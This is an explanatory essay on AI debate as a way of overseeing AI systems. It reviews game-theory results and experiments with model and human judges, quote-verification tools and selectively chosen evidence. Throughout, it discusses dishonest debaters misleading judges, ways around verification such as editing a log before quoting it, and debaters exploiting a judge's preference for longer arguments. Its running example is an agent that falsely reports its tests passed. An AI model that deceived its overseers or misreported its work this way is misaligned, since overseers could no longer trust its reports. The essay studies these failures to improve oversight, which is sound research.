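In feature debate, a debater can reveal facts only one at a time, so it cannot say "all ten runs were clean" and leave the opponent to find an exception. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows how much this matters with a small example.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model of debate, five facts bear on a decision, and each favours one debater or the other. The debater favoured by at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five, but the judge has time to hear only two. At first, the debaters cannot lie and can reveal only facts that favour them. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that give the fewest wrong verdicts across the 32 possible combinations of facts.

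| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins with any two facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks and wins with two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Both debaters reveal one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater reveals a fact and the other replies with one | 3 |

The figures for the last three rules are the best possible for each format. Under the rule with groups, the judge puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in the other. A debater with three facts in its favour always has two in the same group, so it never loses wrongly. A debater with only two facts in its favour wins wrongly in the four cases where both are in the same group.

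When the debaters take turns, the best rule depends on which fact the first debater reveals. If it reveals fact 1, the second debater wins only by replying with fact 2. A reply with fact 3 loses, even though fact 3 is worth just as much, because the judge can infer from it that fact 2, which neither debater has revealed, favours the first debater.

People may interpret replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to counter evidence that education had worsened in Bangkok. The students could cite an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, and half chose Manila, although the cities counted equally.

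Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule under which the judge makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three facts that it says favour it, and the second debater wins only by showing that one of them doesn't favour the first. If the list is accurate, the second debater has nothing to show. If the first debater has fewer than three facts on its side, its list must contain a false claim, and the second debater knows which one it is. The judge sees at most one fact under this rule, whereas under the best rule without such claims, the judge sees two and is wrong in 3 cases out of 32.

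The same approach works for the conjunction, the claim that all ten runs were clean. The honest debater makes the claim, and the opponent has to produce a run that was not clean. Kovařík and Carey think high-level claims like this are an especially promising way to extend their model.

Checking a longer record takes only a few more steps. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters could settle the number of primes below a very large number by repeatedly splitting the range in half. In the training example, A claims 10 false reports in 100 runs, when the log contains 27. A must say how many were in the first 50 runs and how many in the last 50, and the two numbers must add up to 10. At least one of them is wrong, so B picks a half with a wrong number, and A splits that number again. After at most seven splits, a single run is left whose label A and B dispute, and the judge opens that recording.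 The judge can therefore test a claim about all 100 runs by checking A's addition and watching one run. Revealing the runs one by one would take 100 rounds to give the same guarantee.

B can do this only because it knows the log. When the opponent is that well informed, a listener may need very little evidence. According to Glazer and Rubinstein, Lipman and Seppi (1995) found that "little provability" is enough for a listener to believe one party's claim unless an opponent refutes it.

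### An experiment with a limited number of checks

These results assume that the checks are accurate and that the debaters direct them well. In 2026, a researcher posted an experiment on the forum LessWrong in which neither was guaranteed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. The researcher used these to generate 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a trade blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economic position relative to its rival.

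The debaters were two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, and both could read the description. Each made three statements per debate, and the researcher generated three debates per question, or 318 in total. One judge was the same 70B model and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judges could not read the description, but they could ask a third copy of the 70B model whether the text supported particular statements from the debate, and it answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

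The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | 0 checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a small number of checks. For the larger judge, one check raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28, which is unlikely to be chance. The smaller judge's increase with one check, from 59 to 68, could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

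With no checks, the larger judge was right 98% of the time, far above the 50% limit for debaters who can say anything. The most likely explanation is that these debaters did not argue as well as the rules allowed. In the published sample debate, the honest debater said that the alliance's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output. The dishonest debater could have denied this, but it accepted the figure and called it misleading. The correct answers may also have looked more plausible than the wrong ones before any debate, and the experiment had no comparison group of judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

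The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no".

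Errors like this make the verdict less reliable and also weaken the deterrent against lying. In the earlier example, an honest debater wins 50% of the time and a liar wins 80% if the lie goes uncaught. If the judge checks half the time and the checks are always right, lying wins only 40% of the time. But if the checker passes one lie in five and rejects one true statement in five, lying wins 48% of the time and honesty 45%, so a debater again does better by lying.

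The other cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. A stronger judge should make this mistake less often, although people also tend to trust a speaker more after confirming something the speaker said.

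The experiment could not measure deterrence. The researcher gave the same transcripts to judges with different numbers of checks, so the prospect of a check could not affect what the debaters wrote. It was also a small experiment by one person, with only three invented worlds and models that were already old in 2026. The fact-checker was no more capable than the debaters.

The judges themselves also chose what to check, after the debate ended. In the pixel game with cats and dogs, and under the error-free rule, the opponent chooses. An honest debater would have no reason to use a check on a true but irrelevant statement, so letting the debaters choose might remove most of the smaller judge's new errors. It would not help with a fact-checker that rejects true statements, and might make that problem worse, because a dishonest debater could look for true statements the checker is likely to reject.

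## Verified quotes from a hidden text: what judges did with them

The fact-checker in the LessWrong experiment had to interpret a text and sometimes misread it. Software that matches quotations word for word avoids this problem because it tests only whether the quoted words appear in the source. The best-known experiments on information-asymmetric debate use this simpler check.

### How the quote tool works

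In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater puts tags around any passage it presents as a quotation. The software then looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified otherwise. A passage quoted without tags gets no mark. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow, and model judges were instructed to trust only the verified ones.

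Michael and colleagues also showed where in the story each quote came from. A panel beside the debate listed all the quotes in story order, so the judge could see which event happened first.

Both groups limited how much the debaters could write. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Their stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of a story in each round. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per argument.

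A verified mark shows only that the quoted words are in the story, not that they support the debater's answer. In one debate from Michael and colleagues, the question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote was genuine, and after the first round the judge put 70% on the wrong answer.

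The honest debater had already quoted a later scene in which two arrested Cubans complain that a Russian framed them. In its last turn, it added a passage where Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge moved to 99% confidence in the correct answer, remarking that this evidence came later in the story and that the other debater had not contested it. Another judge, who heard only a single consultant arguing for the wrong answer, got the same question wrong.

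### People as debaters and judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers used only questions about science fiction stories, and only those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but every reader with unlimited time got right. They also left out questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

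Between February and August 2023 they ran 413 sessions. The judges were always people, but in some sessions GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human debaters or consultant.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
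| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human experts, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy. A gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good, so the evidence is modest. Consultancy also started only in June, and the group of participants changed over the summer, which slightly weakens the comparison. After adjusting for differences between judges, the result was only just significant.

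Judges saw less of the story in debates (3.5% on average) than in consultancies (5.8%) and still did better. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if no quote supports it. Judges had no such reason to believe a consultant, so consultants had to quote more. This is what Irving and colleagues expected from their game with cats and dogs, where most of the pixels never had to be shown.

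The researchers reviewed the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In a quarter, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. Each debate accounts for about 4 percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Judges were also overconfident when they were nearly certain. When they put 95% or more on an answer in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

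Consultancy failed in a different way. In 52% of the mistakes, the judge never got the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A dishonest consultant could say that nothing in the story supported the other answer. Judges learned to ask for the lines just before and after a quote, or for passages, sometimes picked at random, from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. Even so, dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

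GPT-4 was a much weaker debater than the human experts. It quoted less than half as much, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Consultancy therefore looked safer than it would with a more skilful liar, and the researchers found no advantage for debate over consultancy.

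### Stronger model debaters

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments soon afterwards, from November 2023 to January 2024, and did find an advantage with model debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge.

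| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. Khan and colleagues did not test human judges with the story, but readers in an earlier study scored 89% on a somewhat harder set of questions. The 60% for people with no debate comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. The comparison with consultancy is better controlled, and both kinds of judge were more accurate with debate.

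People were better judges than the model under every method. They tended to be less confident than their accuracy warranted, which made their confidence useful. Keeping only the judgements with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the total, raised accuracy in debates without judge questions to 94%. Pooling several people's judgements on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised it to between 95% and 98%.

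GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. Its verdict sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and in some of these cases it was more than 98% confident both times. It also preferred longer arguments, whatever their quality. The researchers partly protected the 76% result against these faults by having the model judge each debate in both orders and by keeping the arguments to similar lengths.

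Human judges picked the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the debate errors, the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly, often missing a passage in the story that clearly supported the correct answer or contradicted the opponent. In 26% of the errors, the correct answer was hard to show with quotes, and in 14% it required the reader to infer a good deal beyond the text. These categories overlap. A better debater would find better quotes, but it is less clear how much it could help when no short passage supports the answer.

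### How much of the work the quotes did

Khan and colleagues tested the quote tool by comparing debates in which the debaters could present only arguments, only quotes, or both. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone.

The drop with arguments alone is expected if either side can invent whatever suits it. For the same reason, Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence.

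The explanations of the quotes helped the dishonest side more. This half of the result is more surprising, since explaining a quote ought to help a judge understand it. The researchers still kept the explanations, because a bare list of quotes is unnatural for a person to read. They ran this comparison only with a model judge, so people might respond differently. In an earlier survey of the human judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on the quotes.

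Verification marks help only if the judge pays attention to them, and at first the model judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. In debates on 150 questions, the researchers changed one side's quotes from verified to unverified without changing the words. With the original instructions, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side lost its verified marks.

They then rewrote the instructions to explain the tool and stress its importance. Accuracy was then high when the wrong side's quotes were marked unverified and low when the right side's were. The new instructions had worked, but the test also shows how heavily the judge could come to depend on the tool. If the software had rejected genuine quotes because of a formatting error, the judge would have turned against an honest debater. Model judges also still accepted some unverified quotes despite the new instructions.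 Wan and colleagues' results with GPT-5 suggest that stronger models still have this weakness.

Once the judge discounts unverified quotes, inventing them becomes a poor strategy. Among the debaters Khan and colleagues compared, the more persuasive ones used more verified quotes, and the weaker ones were more likely to make quotes up. Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts also increased the number of verified quotes, although nobody selected for honesty directly. Debate is supposed to create this pressure towards honesty, which here applies only to claims about what the story contains.

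### Debates that did not help, and other hidden texts

Two earlier experiments with human debaters, both published by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues in 2022, found no significant benefit. Both used questions from the same collection, one with a single turn of debate and the other with two. Michael and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the debates were too short for anyone to have to defend a claim for long, the judges could not ask questions, and the judges could read the story themselves for 90 seconds. They may have learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters' excerpts.

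Later evidence points to the 90 seconds. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions, and that more rounds did not make model judges more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between one round and three. But these later debaters were models, and people may make better use of extra rounds.

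Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also checked whether the results held beyond science fiction. They used three tasks with a hidden article. One used the same story questions, one used questions about short articles, and one used very difficult science questions with an article that explains the answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated using a tool that checked its quotes, and four models of varying strength judged.

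Three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone without the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. A judge apparently needs some ability of its own to benefit from a debate.

All four judges did best when they read the article. Even the weakest judge did better with the full text than with a debate between two stronger models. A debate with quotes is therefore a useful substitute when the judge can't read the source or there is too much of it. If an experiment log is short enough to read, the judge should be able to read it.

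Kenton and colleagues also compared debate and consultancy using only cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given itself. On the tasks with hidden articles, that answer was correct 88% of the time, so agreeing with the consultant was usually right, and consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in a debate. A supervisor who wants to correct a model's mistakes, and not just reward its successes, would probably accept the lower overall accuracy.

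### Debaters selected to persuade

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. How accuracy changed as debaters improved may be a better guide to current systems.

Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from several language models with different amounts of selection or revision, and rated each by how often it won, much as chess players are rated. When two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other, the judge was right more often. Debaters became more persuasive on both sides, but gained more when they argued for the correct answer. With consultants, however, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Human judges were less accurate when two weaker models debated than when two stronger ones did.

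Kenton and colleagues found a similar but smaller trend for debate. It was clearer on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge than on those where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Having Gemini Pro 1.5 pick the best of four drafts did not significantly change accuracy.

None of these debaters was trained with rewards for winning, the method in the original proposal. According to Kenton and colleagues, Radhakrishnan trained debaters this way in 2023 and reported promising results, but with single-turn debates and no human judges. Picking the best of 16 drafts puts milder pressure on debaters to win, and months of training could expose weaknesses in the judge that 16 drafts do not.

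One such weakness had already appeared when Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 200 or 300 words instead of 100. The debaters' ratings went up, apparently because the judge preferred longer arguments. Training would quickly teach debaters to exploit this. Word limits prevent it, but only because someone had noticed the problem. Tailoring arguments to the judge, though, did no harm in their tests. Accuracy rose more when the judge model also chose between the debaters' drafts than when a different model chose.

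The models' reluctance to lie may have inflated the judges' accuracy. Their developers had trained them to be honest, and debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. The researchers repeatedly reworked their prompts to prevent this. Concessions make the judge's decision easier, so some of the measured accuracy may disappear once debaters learn to defend false answers wholeheartedly. The verified quotes would still be genuine, since training a debater can't change the text of a published story, but the arguments around them would become more misleading.

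### From a story to an experiment log

A verified quote from a story is valuable evidence because the story is fixed, neither debater wrote it, both can search it, and a reader can understand a passage on its own. A log of experiments may lack any of these properties. In the training example, Debater A claims 10 false reports, but the log records 27.

Most of the stories had been in print for decades, but a log is a file that its keeper can edit until the software checks a quotation. If A relabels 17 entries and then quotes them, the software will find exact matches and mark every quote as verified. Lodging a copy of the log, or a commitment to it (a fingerprint that reveals later changes), with someone else before the debate would prevent this, unless A had already altered the entries.

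Exact matching also works better for words than for numbers. If the software accepts any text that appears in the source, a debater can quote "7 false reports" from a line that reads "27 false reports". If it ignores punctuation, as the tool in Khan and colleagues did, a rate of 3.0% may match a rate of 30%. These faults would be easy to fix, but a tool built for prose needs some redesign before it can handle data.

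Who wrote the source is a harder question. In fiction, the text determines the facts. If the narrator describes Pashkov leaving the invoice in a stolen car, he left it there. A log only reports events that happened outside it, so it is more convincing if software outside A's control recorded what the agent did. Even then, somebody had to compare the agent's account with the recording and label it accurate or false. When the debaters dispute a label, a quote from the recording is stronger evidence than a quote of the label.

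It also matters a great deal whether both debaters hold the log. In the story experiments, the opponent knew the whole text and could answer a misleading quote with a better one. B cannot do this if only A holds the log. The closest evidence for that case comes from consultancy, and it is at best a rough guide. In both experiments, human judges were 10 percentage points less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and GPT-4-Turbo was 22 points less accurate. B could still ask for parts of the record that A had not mentioned, as the judges did, provided the record was complete and A could not edit it first.

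If each debater ran its own experiment, the tool could verify quotes that conflict. Debater A might quote a count of 10 false reports from its log and debater B a count of 27 from its own, and the tool would mark both quotes as verified. When two passages from one story seem to conflict, reading more of the story can reconcile them. With separate logs there is no shared text to consult, so the judge has to decide which log to believe.

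Finally, a log entry may mean little by itself. An entry showing that 14 of 15 tests passed is evidence of a false report only if the agent claimed that all 15 had passed and the remaining test was working properly. The debaters would have to explain this, and explanations were the part of the debate that made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate.

Even entries that need no explanation are hard to use as evidence for a claim about a rate. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work less well for knowledge drawn from many examples, because such knowledge may not reduce to a few quotable passages. In their human debates, the two sides together quoted about 980 characters on average. At 60 characters per log entry, that would cover about 16 of the 200 runs. Eight entries drawn at random from each group would contain, on average, 2.4 false reports without the change and 2.2 with it, so the judge would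 learn almost nothing from them.

The total is much easier to quote, since "27 false reports in 100 runs" fits on one line, but it is also the easiest line to fake. If both debaters hold the log, B can expose a false total by asking A for a subtotal for each half of the runs, then repeating this with a half whose subtotal is wrong until a single disputed run is left. B can then quote the recording of that run. This does not work if only A holds the log.

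## Data excerpts that are true and misleading

Suppose software outside the debaters' control recorded the training experiment, and Debater A and Debater B both hold the complete log but cannot alter it. Each may show the judge ten of the 100 runs with the training change. A shows ten clean runs, and B shows ten runs that ended in a false report. Both selections are data excerpts, genuine parts of the log that a debater has picked out, and all twenty entries are accurate.

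The judge now knows that the log contains at least ten clean runs and at least ten false reports, so the total number of false reports could be anything from 10 to 90. Both excerpts could come from a log with 27 false reports or from one with only 10, since B can show all ten and A can choose from the 90 clean runs. In practice, the judge has learned only that both kinds of run exist, which nobody disputed.

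A judge who treats the twenty runs as a random sample will estimate a false-report rate of 50%, because half of them ended in a false report. That is far above both A's 10% and the 27% in the log. If A had room for 30 runs and B for ten, the same method would give 25%. The estimate depends on how much space each debater had and hardly at all on the rate in the log.

Letting each debater show more runs would help in this case. A claims there are ten false reports, so B can't refute A by showing ten, but could by showing eleven. If each debater could show twenty runs, B could show twenty false reports from a log that has 27, but only ten from a log that has 10.

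### Adding up the evidence

Kovařík and Carey model what happens when a judge takes each excerpt at face value. The question has two possible answers, and the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the answer is fixed. The model expresses the judge's belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. With logarithms to base 2, zero means even odds, and each further point doubles the odds. A piece of evidence *e* moves the log-odds in A's favour by

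log [ P(*e* if A is right) / P(*e* if B is right) ].

Because the pieces are independent, these amounts simply add up. Each debater does best by playing its strongest pieces, whatever the opponent plays, so it makes no difference who speaks first. After *N* rounds the judge's log-odds in favour of A are

prior log-odds + A's *N* strongest pieces − B's *N* strongest pieces.

A judge who saw everything would add up all of A's evidence and all of B's. The actual judge's error is therefore the evidence A has not shown minus the evidence B has not shown.

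Suppose the judge starts at even odds. A has four pieces of evidence worth 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 points, and B has five pieces worth 2 points each.

| Rounds | Total shown by A | Total shown by B | Log-odds for A | Judge's probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 67% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 41% |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 20% |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 6% |

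Debater A wins if the debate lasts one or two rounds and loses if it is longer. Short debates favour the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong pieces, but experiment logs usually consist of many weak pieces of evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to single runs. Suppose the judge is choosing between a false-report rate of 27% and one of 10%. A false report is 2.7 times as likely at the higher rate, which gives B 1.43 points. A clean run is only 1.23 times as likely at the lower rate, which gives A 0.30 points. Ten false reports and ten clean runs therefore put B ahead by 11.3 points, or odds of about 2,500 to 1.

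The judge reaches those odds whichever log the debaters hold. The verdict is right if the log has 27 false reports but wrong if it has 10. In the second case, B has already shown every false report, while A still has 80 clean runs worth about 24 points, and the complete log would favour A by more than 7,000 to 1. A judge who asked why it was seeing these runs would realise that B could have shown ten false reports from either log, and would stay at even odds.

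Kovařík and Carey point out that when debaters present their strongest evidence first, nothing a debater presents later can be worth more than their latest piece. In the table, A leads by 1 point after two rounds and B's last piece was worth 2, so one more round could change the winner. If B's last piece had been worth 0.5, the judge could stop a three-round debate after the second round. A judge who knows how many relevant pieces exist can also limit the total error. For the training log, that limit is too large to help, because 80 runs are unseen and each is worth up to 1.43 points, for a total of about 115 points.

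### When the two selections cancel out

Selection by both debaters does no harm when they leave equal amounts of evidence unshown. This happens if they hold similar evidence, or if each debater's evidence weakens so quickly after the strongest items that little of value is left unshown. Adversarial courts depend on something similar. Michael and colleagues write that a zealous advocate for each side is supposed to bring the best evidence before the court, and that a process may miss important evidence if it neglects one side's perspective.

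The honest debater also has to choose good excerpts. In one failed debate from Khan and colleagues, about which of two characters had spoken a line, the debater defending the correct answer picked a poor quote and repeated it in later rounds. The judge complained that no verified quote included words like "said Paul".

Another problem is that pieces of evidence may not be independent. Ten false reports might all come from one broken testing tool that gave the agent wrong results, and adding up their log-odds would count the same fault ten times. B has no reason to mention the tool, but A does, and since A holds the log, it can show that all ten runs used the tool.

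The most common failure is probably the one in the opening example, where one side has far more evidence but both have enough to fill their space. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. Each economist must submit four historical examples, and the politician verifies all eight. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. Both can find four, so the politician can't tell from the verified examples which economist has more support.

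The proposed solution is to reward examples for an arbitrary feature, such as a country name with seven letters. The feature has no bearing on wages, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit. In one version, the politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random, separately for each economist, and rules for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples has 35,960 possible sets and the economist with 8 has 70, so the economist with 8 holds the highest-ranked set only about 0.2% of the time. If each submitted a single example instead, the economist with 8 would win 20% of the time (8 out of 40).

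This version works even if neither economist knows which examples the other has. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a more elaborate rule can bring the error below 0.004% if each economist does know. That rule would be hard to use because the politician would have to specify, at least implicitly, a table of about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

In the training log, clean runs outnumber false reports whether there are 27 false reports or 10, so a judge who favours the side with more examples would always pick A. The judge needs to know how many false reports there are. The judge could ask B for every false report among runs selected by an arbitrary feature, such as a run number ending in 3 or 7. B then can't choose which runs to search, and the number of false reports it finds depends on how many the log contains. Run numbers may follow a pattern, though, for example if the tasks repeated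 every ten runs. Choosing the runs at random avoids this problem.

### Letting the judge draw the runs

Suppose the judge draws 20 or 50 of the 100 changed runs at random, without drawing any run twice. If the log contains *K* false reports, a sample of *n* runs contains *nK*/100 on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

√[ *n* × (*K*/100) × (1 − *K*/100) × (100 − *n*)/99 ].

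The last factor reduces the variation as the sample includes more of the log, and reaches zero when the judge reads all 100 runs.

| Runs drawn | False reports expected if the log has 27 | False reports expected if the log has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.4 (standard deviation 1.8) | 2.0 (standard deviation 1.2) |
| 50 | 13.5 (standard deviation 2.2) | 5.0 (standard deviation 1.5) |

With 20 random runs, the two ranges overlap. A judge who rules for A on three or fewer false reports and for B on four or more will be wrong 14% of the time if the log has 27 false reports, and 11% of the time if it has 10. With 50 random runs and a cutoff between eight and nine, both error rates fall to about 1%. The 20 runs that the debaters picked gave no information about which total was correct.

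A dishonest debater can do little about a random draw if the log is already fixed and the draw is unpredictable. The debaters can make the draw themselves with a method from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Each debater names a number from 0 to 99 without seeing the other's, and the judge adds the two and subtracts 100 if the sum is 100 or more. As long as one debater names its number at random, the other cannot influence the result.

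Random draws often miss rare events. If the agent deleted a user's files in one run out of 100, a sample of 20 will miss that run 80% of the time, whereas B can show it. A debate about an experiment will often need both methods, because chosen excerpts can settle whether something ever happened, while random draws are much better at showing how often it happened.

### Summary counts

A can also state a total for the whole log and let B challenge it by repeated halving, which narrows a false total to one disputed run. The judge then gets an exact answer from a single recording, while 50 random draws still leave an error of about 1%.

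A count also helps the judge weigh the excerpts, because ten clean runs are weaker evidence if A chose them from 73. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge could use counts of both kinds of run to work out how much evidence of each kind remains.

Counts can themselves be selective. Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks involved writing code, and 2 of those ended in a false report. A can truthfully report a rate of 5% on coding tasks, and B will find no error in the figure. The other 60 tasks produced 25 false reports, a rate of 42%. B can correct the impression by giving the total, so the rules should allow a reply to any count. A stricter rule would require the total alongside every count for a subgroup.

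Random draws are still useful when the debaters agree on how many reports were false, because that count depends on what they label false. If an agent ran 15 tests, saw 14 pass and wrote "tests pass", one reader might call that false and another careless. Twenty randomly drawn runs would show the judge how often such cases come up and whether it would have labelled them the same way. B may not point out a loose definition if it suits B's case too.

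### True fragments and missing links

A set of true statements can suggest a conclusion that none of them supports. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language models accept such conclusions. They used 1,090 rumours from six public events discussed on Twitter, including the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour, the models read a series of posts whose factual statements matched the source records, and which suggested the rumour without presenting it as established fact.

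Each model first interpreted the posts without knowing which rumour the test concerned, then said whether the posts supported that rumour. Hu and colleagues ran this test five times per rumour on each of 14 models. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku.

In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another, it took a count of 13 people at the Sydney siege to be the number of hostages. Hu and colleagues asked two models for step-by-step reasoning on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, but this did not help. Acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other.

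Excerpts from an experiment log can mislead in a similar way. Debater A might show that somebody updated the training code on Tuesday and that Wednesday's runs contained fewer false reports. Both entries are true, but Wednesday's tasks may have been easier. Verifying the quotes doesn't prevent the mistake, because it is the judge who wrongly infers that the update caused the drop.

Neither majority voting nor review by another model removed many of these errors. When a rumour counted as accepted only if at least three of the five runs endorsed it, the acceptance rate was still 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the model family. Hu and colleagues also gave another model the original posts and all five written interpretations, and it accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence. A panel of judges who read the same debate would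 have the same weakness.

These rates probably overstate the danger in a debate, because nobody argued against the rumour. An opponent with the source records could have pointed out that the records did not give the order of deaths. Some models may also have known the rumours already and believed them for other reasons. All the models were at least about a year old by late 2026, and newer ones may be more careful.

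Hu and colleagues then tried to find the fault by looking for the most influential post. Removing it reversed a model's acceptance in 15.5% of cases on average, compared with 4.8% for a post removed at random. But influence was a poor sign of deception: in invented worlds where the researchers could check every fact, posts that properly established a conclusion produced much the same pattern of influence as posts that only suggested it.

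A check for direct support worked better. A separate model read each post and decided whether it would establish the claim if accurate. For example, reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals make an airport closure plausible, but an official closure notice would establish it. If the posts favored a claim but none of them established it, the judging model received a warning and could answer "uncertain".

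Hu and colleagues tested this on 158 rumours and 80 true claims with four models. Decisions improved by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with fictional names and newly written posts. However, a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66%, because the scoring treated "uncertain" as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim. With the warnings, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% when the names were fictional, and lower when they were original. Some of the gain must come from the models becoming more cautious about every claim.

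The check also found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims with the original names. It looks for a single post that establishes the claim, but some true claims need several. A false-report rate, for example, can't be established by a single run. The check would therefore cast doubt on an honest claim of 27% based on individual runs, though it would accept a line in the log that gave the total. For debates about experiments, it would be more useful to have the debater name the entries behind each step and let the opponent attack the step.

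### Slanted evidence and a correct verdict

The misleading excerpts discussed so far do harm by causing a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider what else a debater can convey when the verdict is correct. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and wins. Many true facts would prove the point, but the debater picks those that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge then also forms a belief about who is to blame, which the debate never tested.

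B could mislead the judge with true excerpts from the training log. After establishing the total of 27, it might show the judge ten false reports, all from tasks written by one contractor. The verdict against A would be right, but the judge might also drop the contractor, whose tasks may have been no worse than the rest. A has little reason to object, because the contractor doesn't affect who wins.

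Holland and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The debaters argue over a long computation with *T* random steps. At each step, the first debater reports the probability that the next digit is 1, and the two then draw the digit using that probability. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge settles the challenge by sampling the step repeatedly. Sampling is imprecise, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. The size of the errors allowed depends on a number *d*, which is at least 150 and is larger for computations whose outcome is more sensitive to changes in the individual steps.

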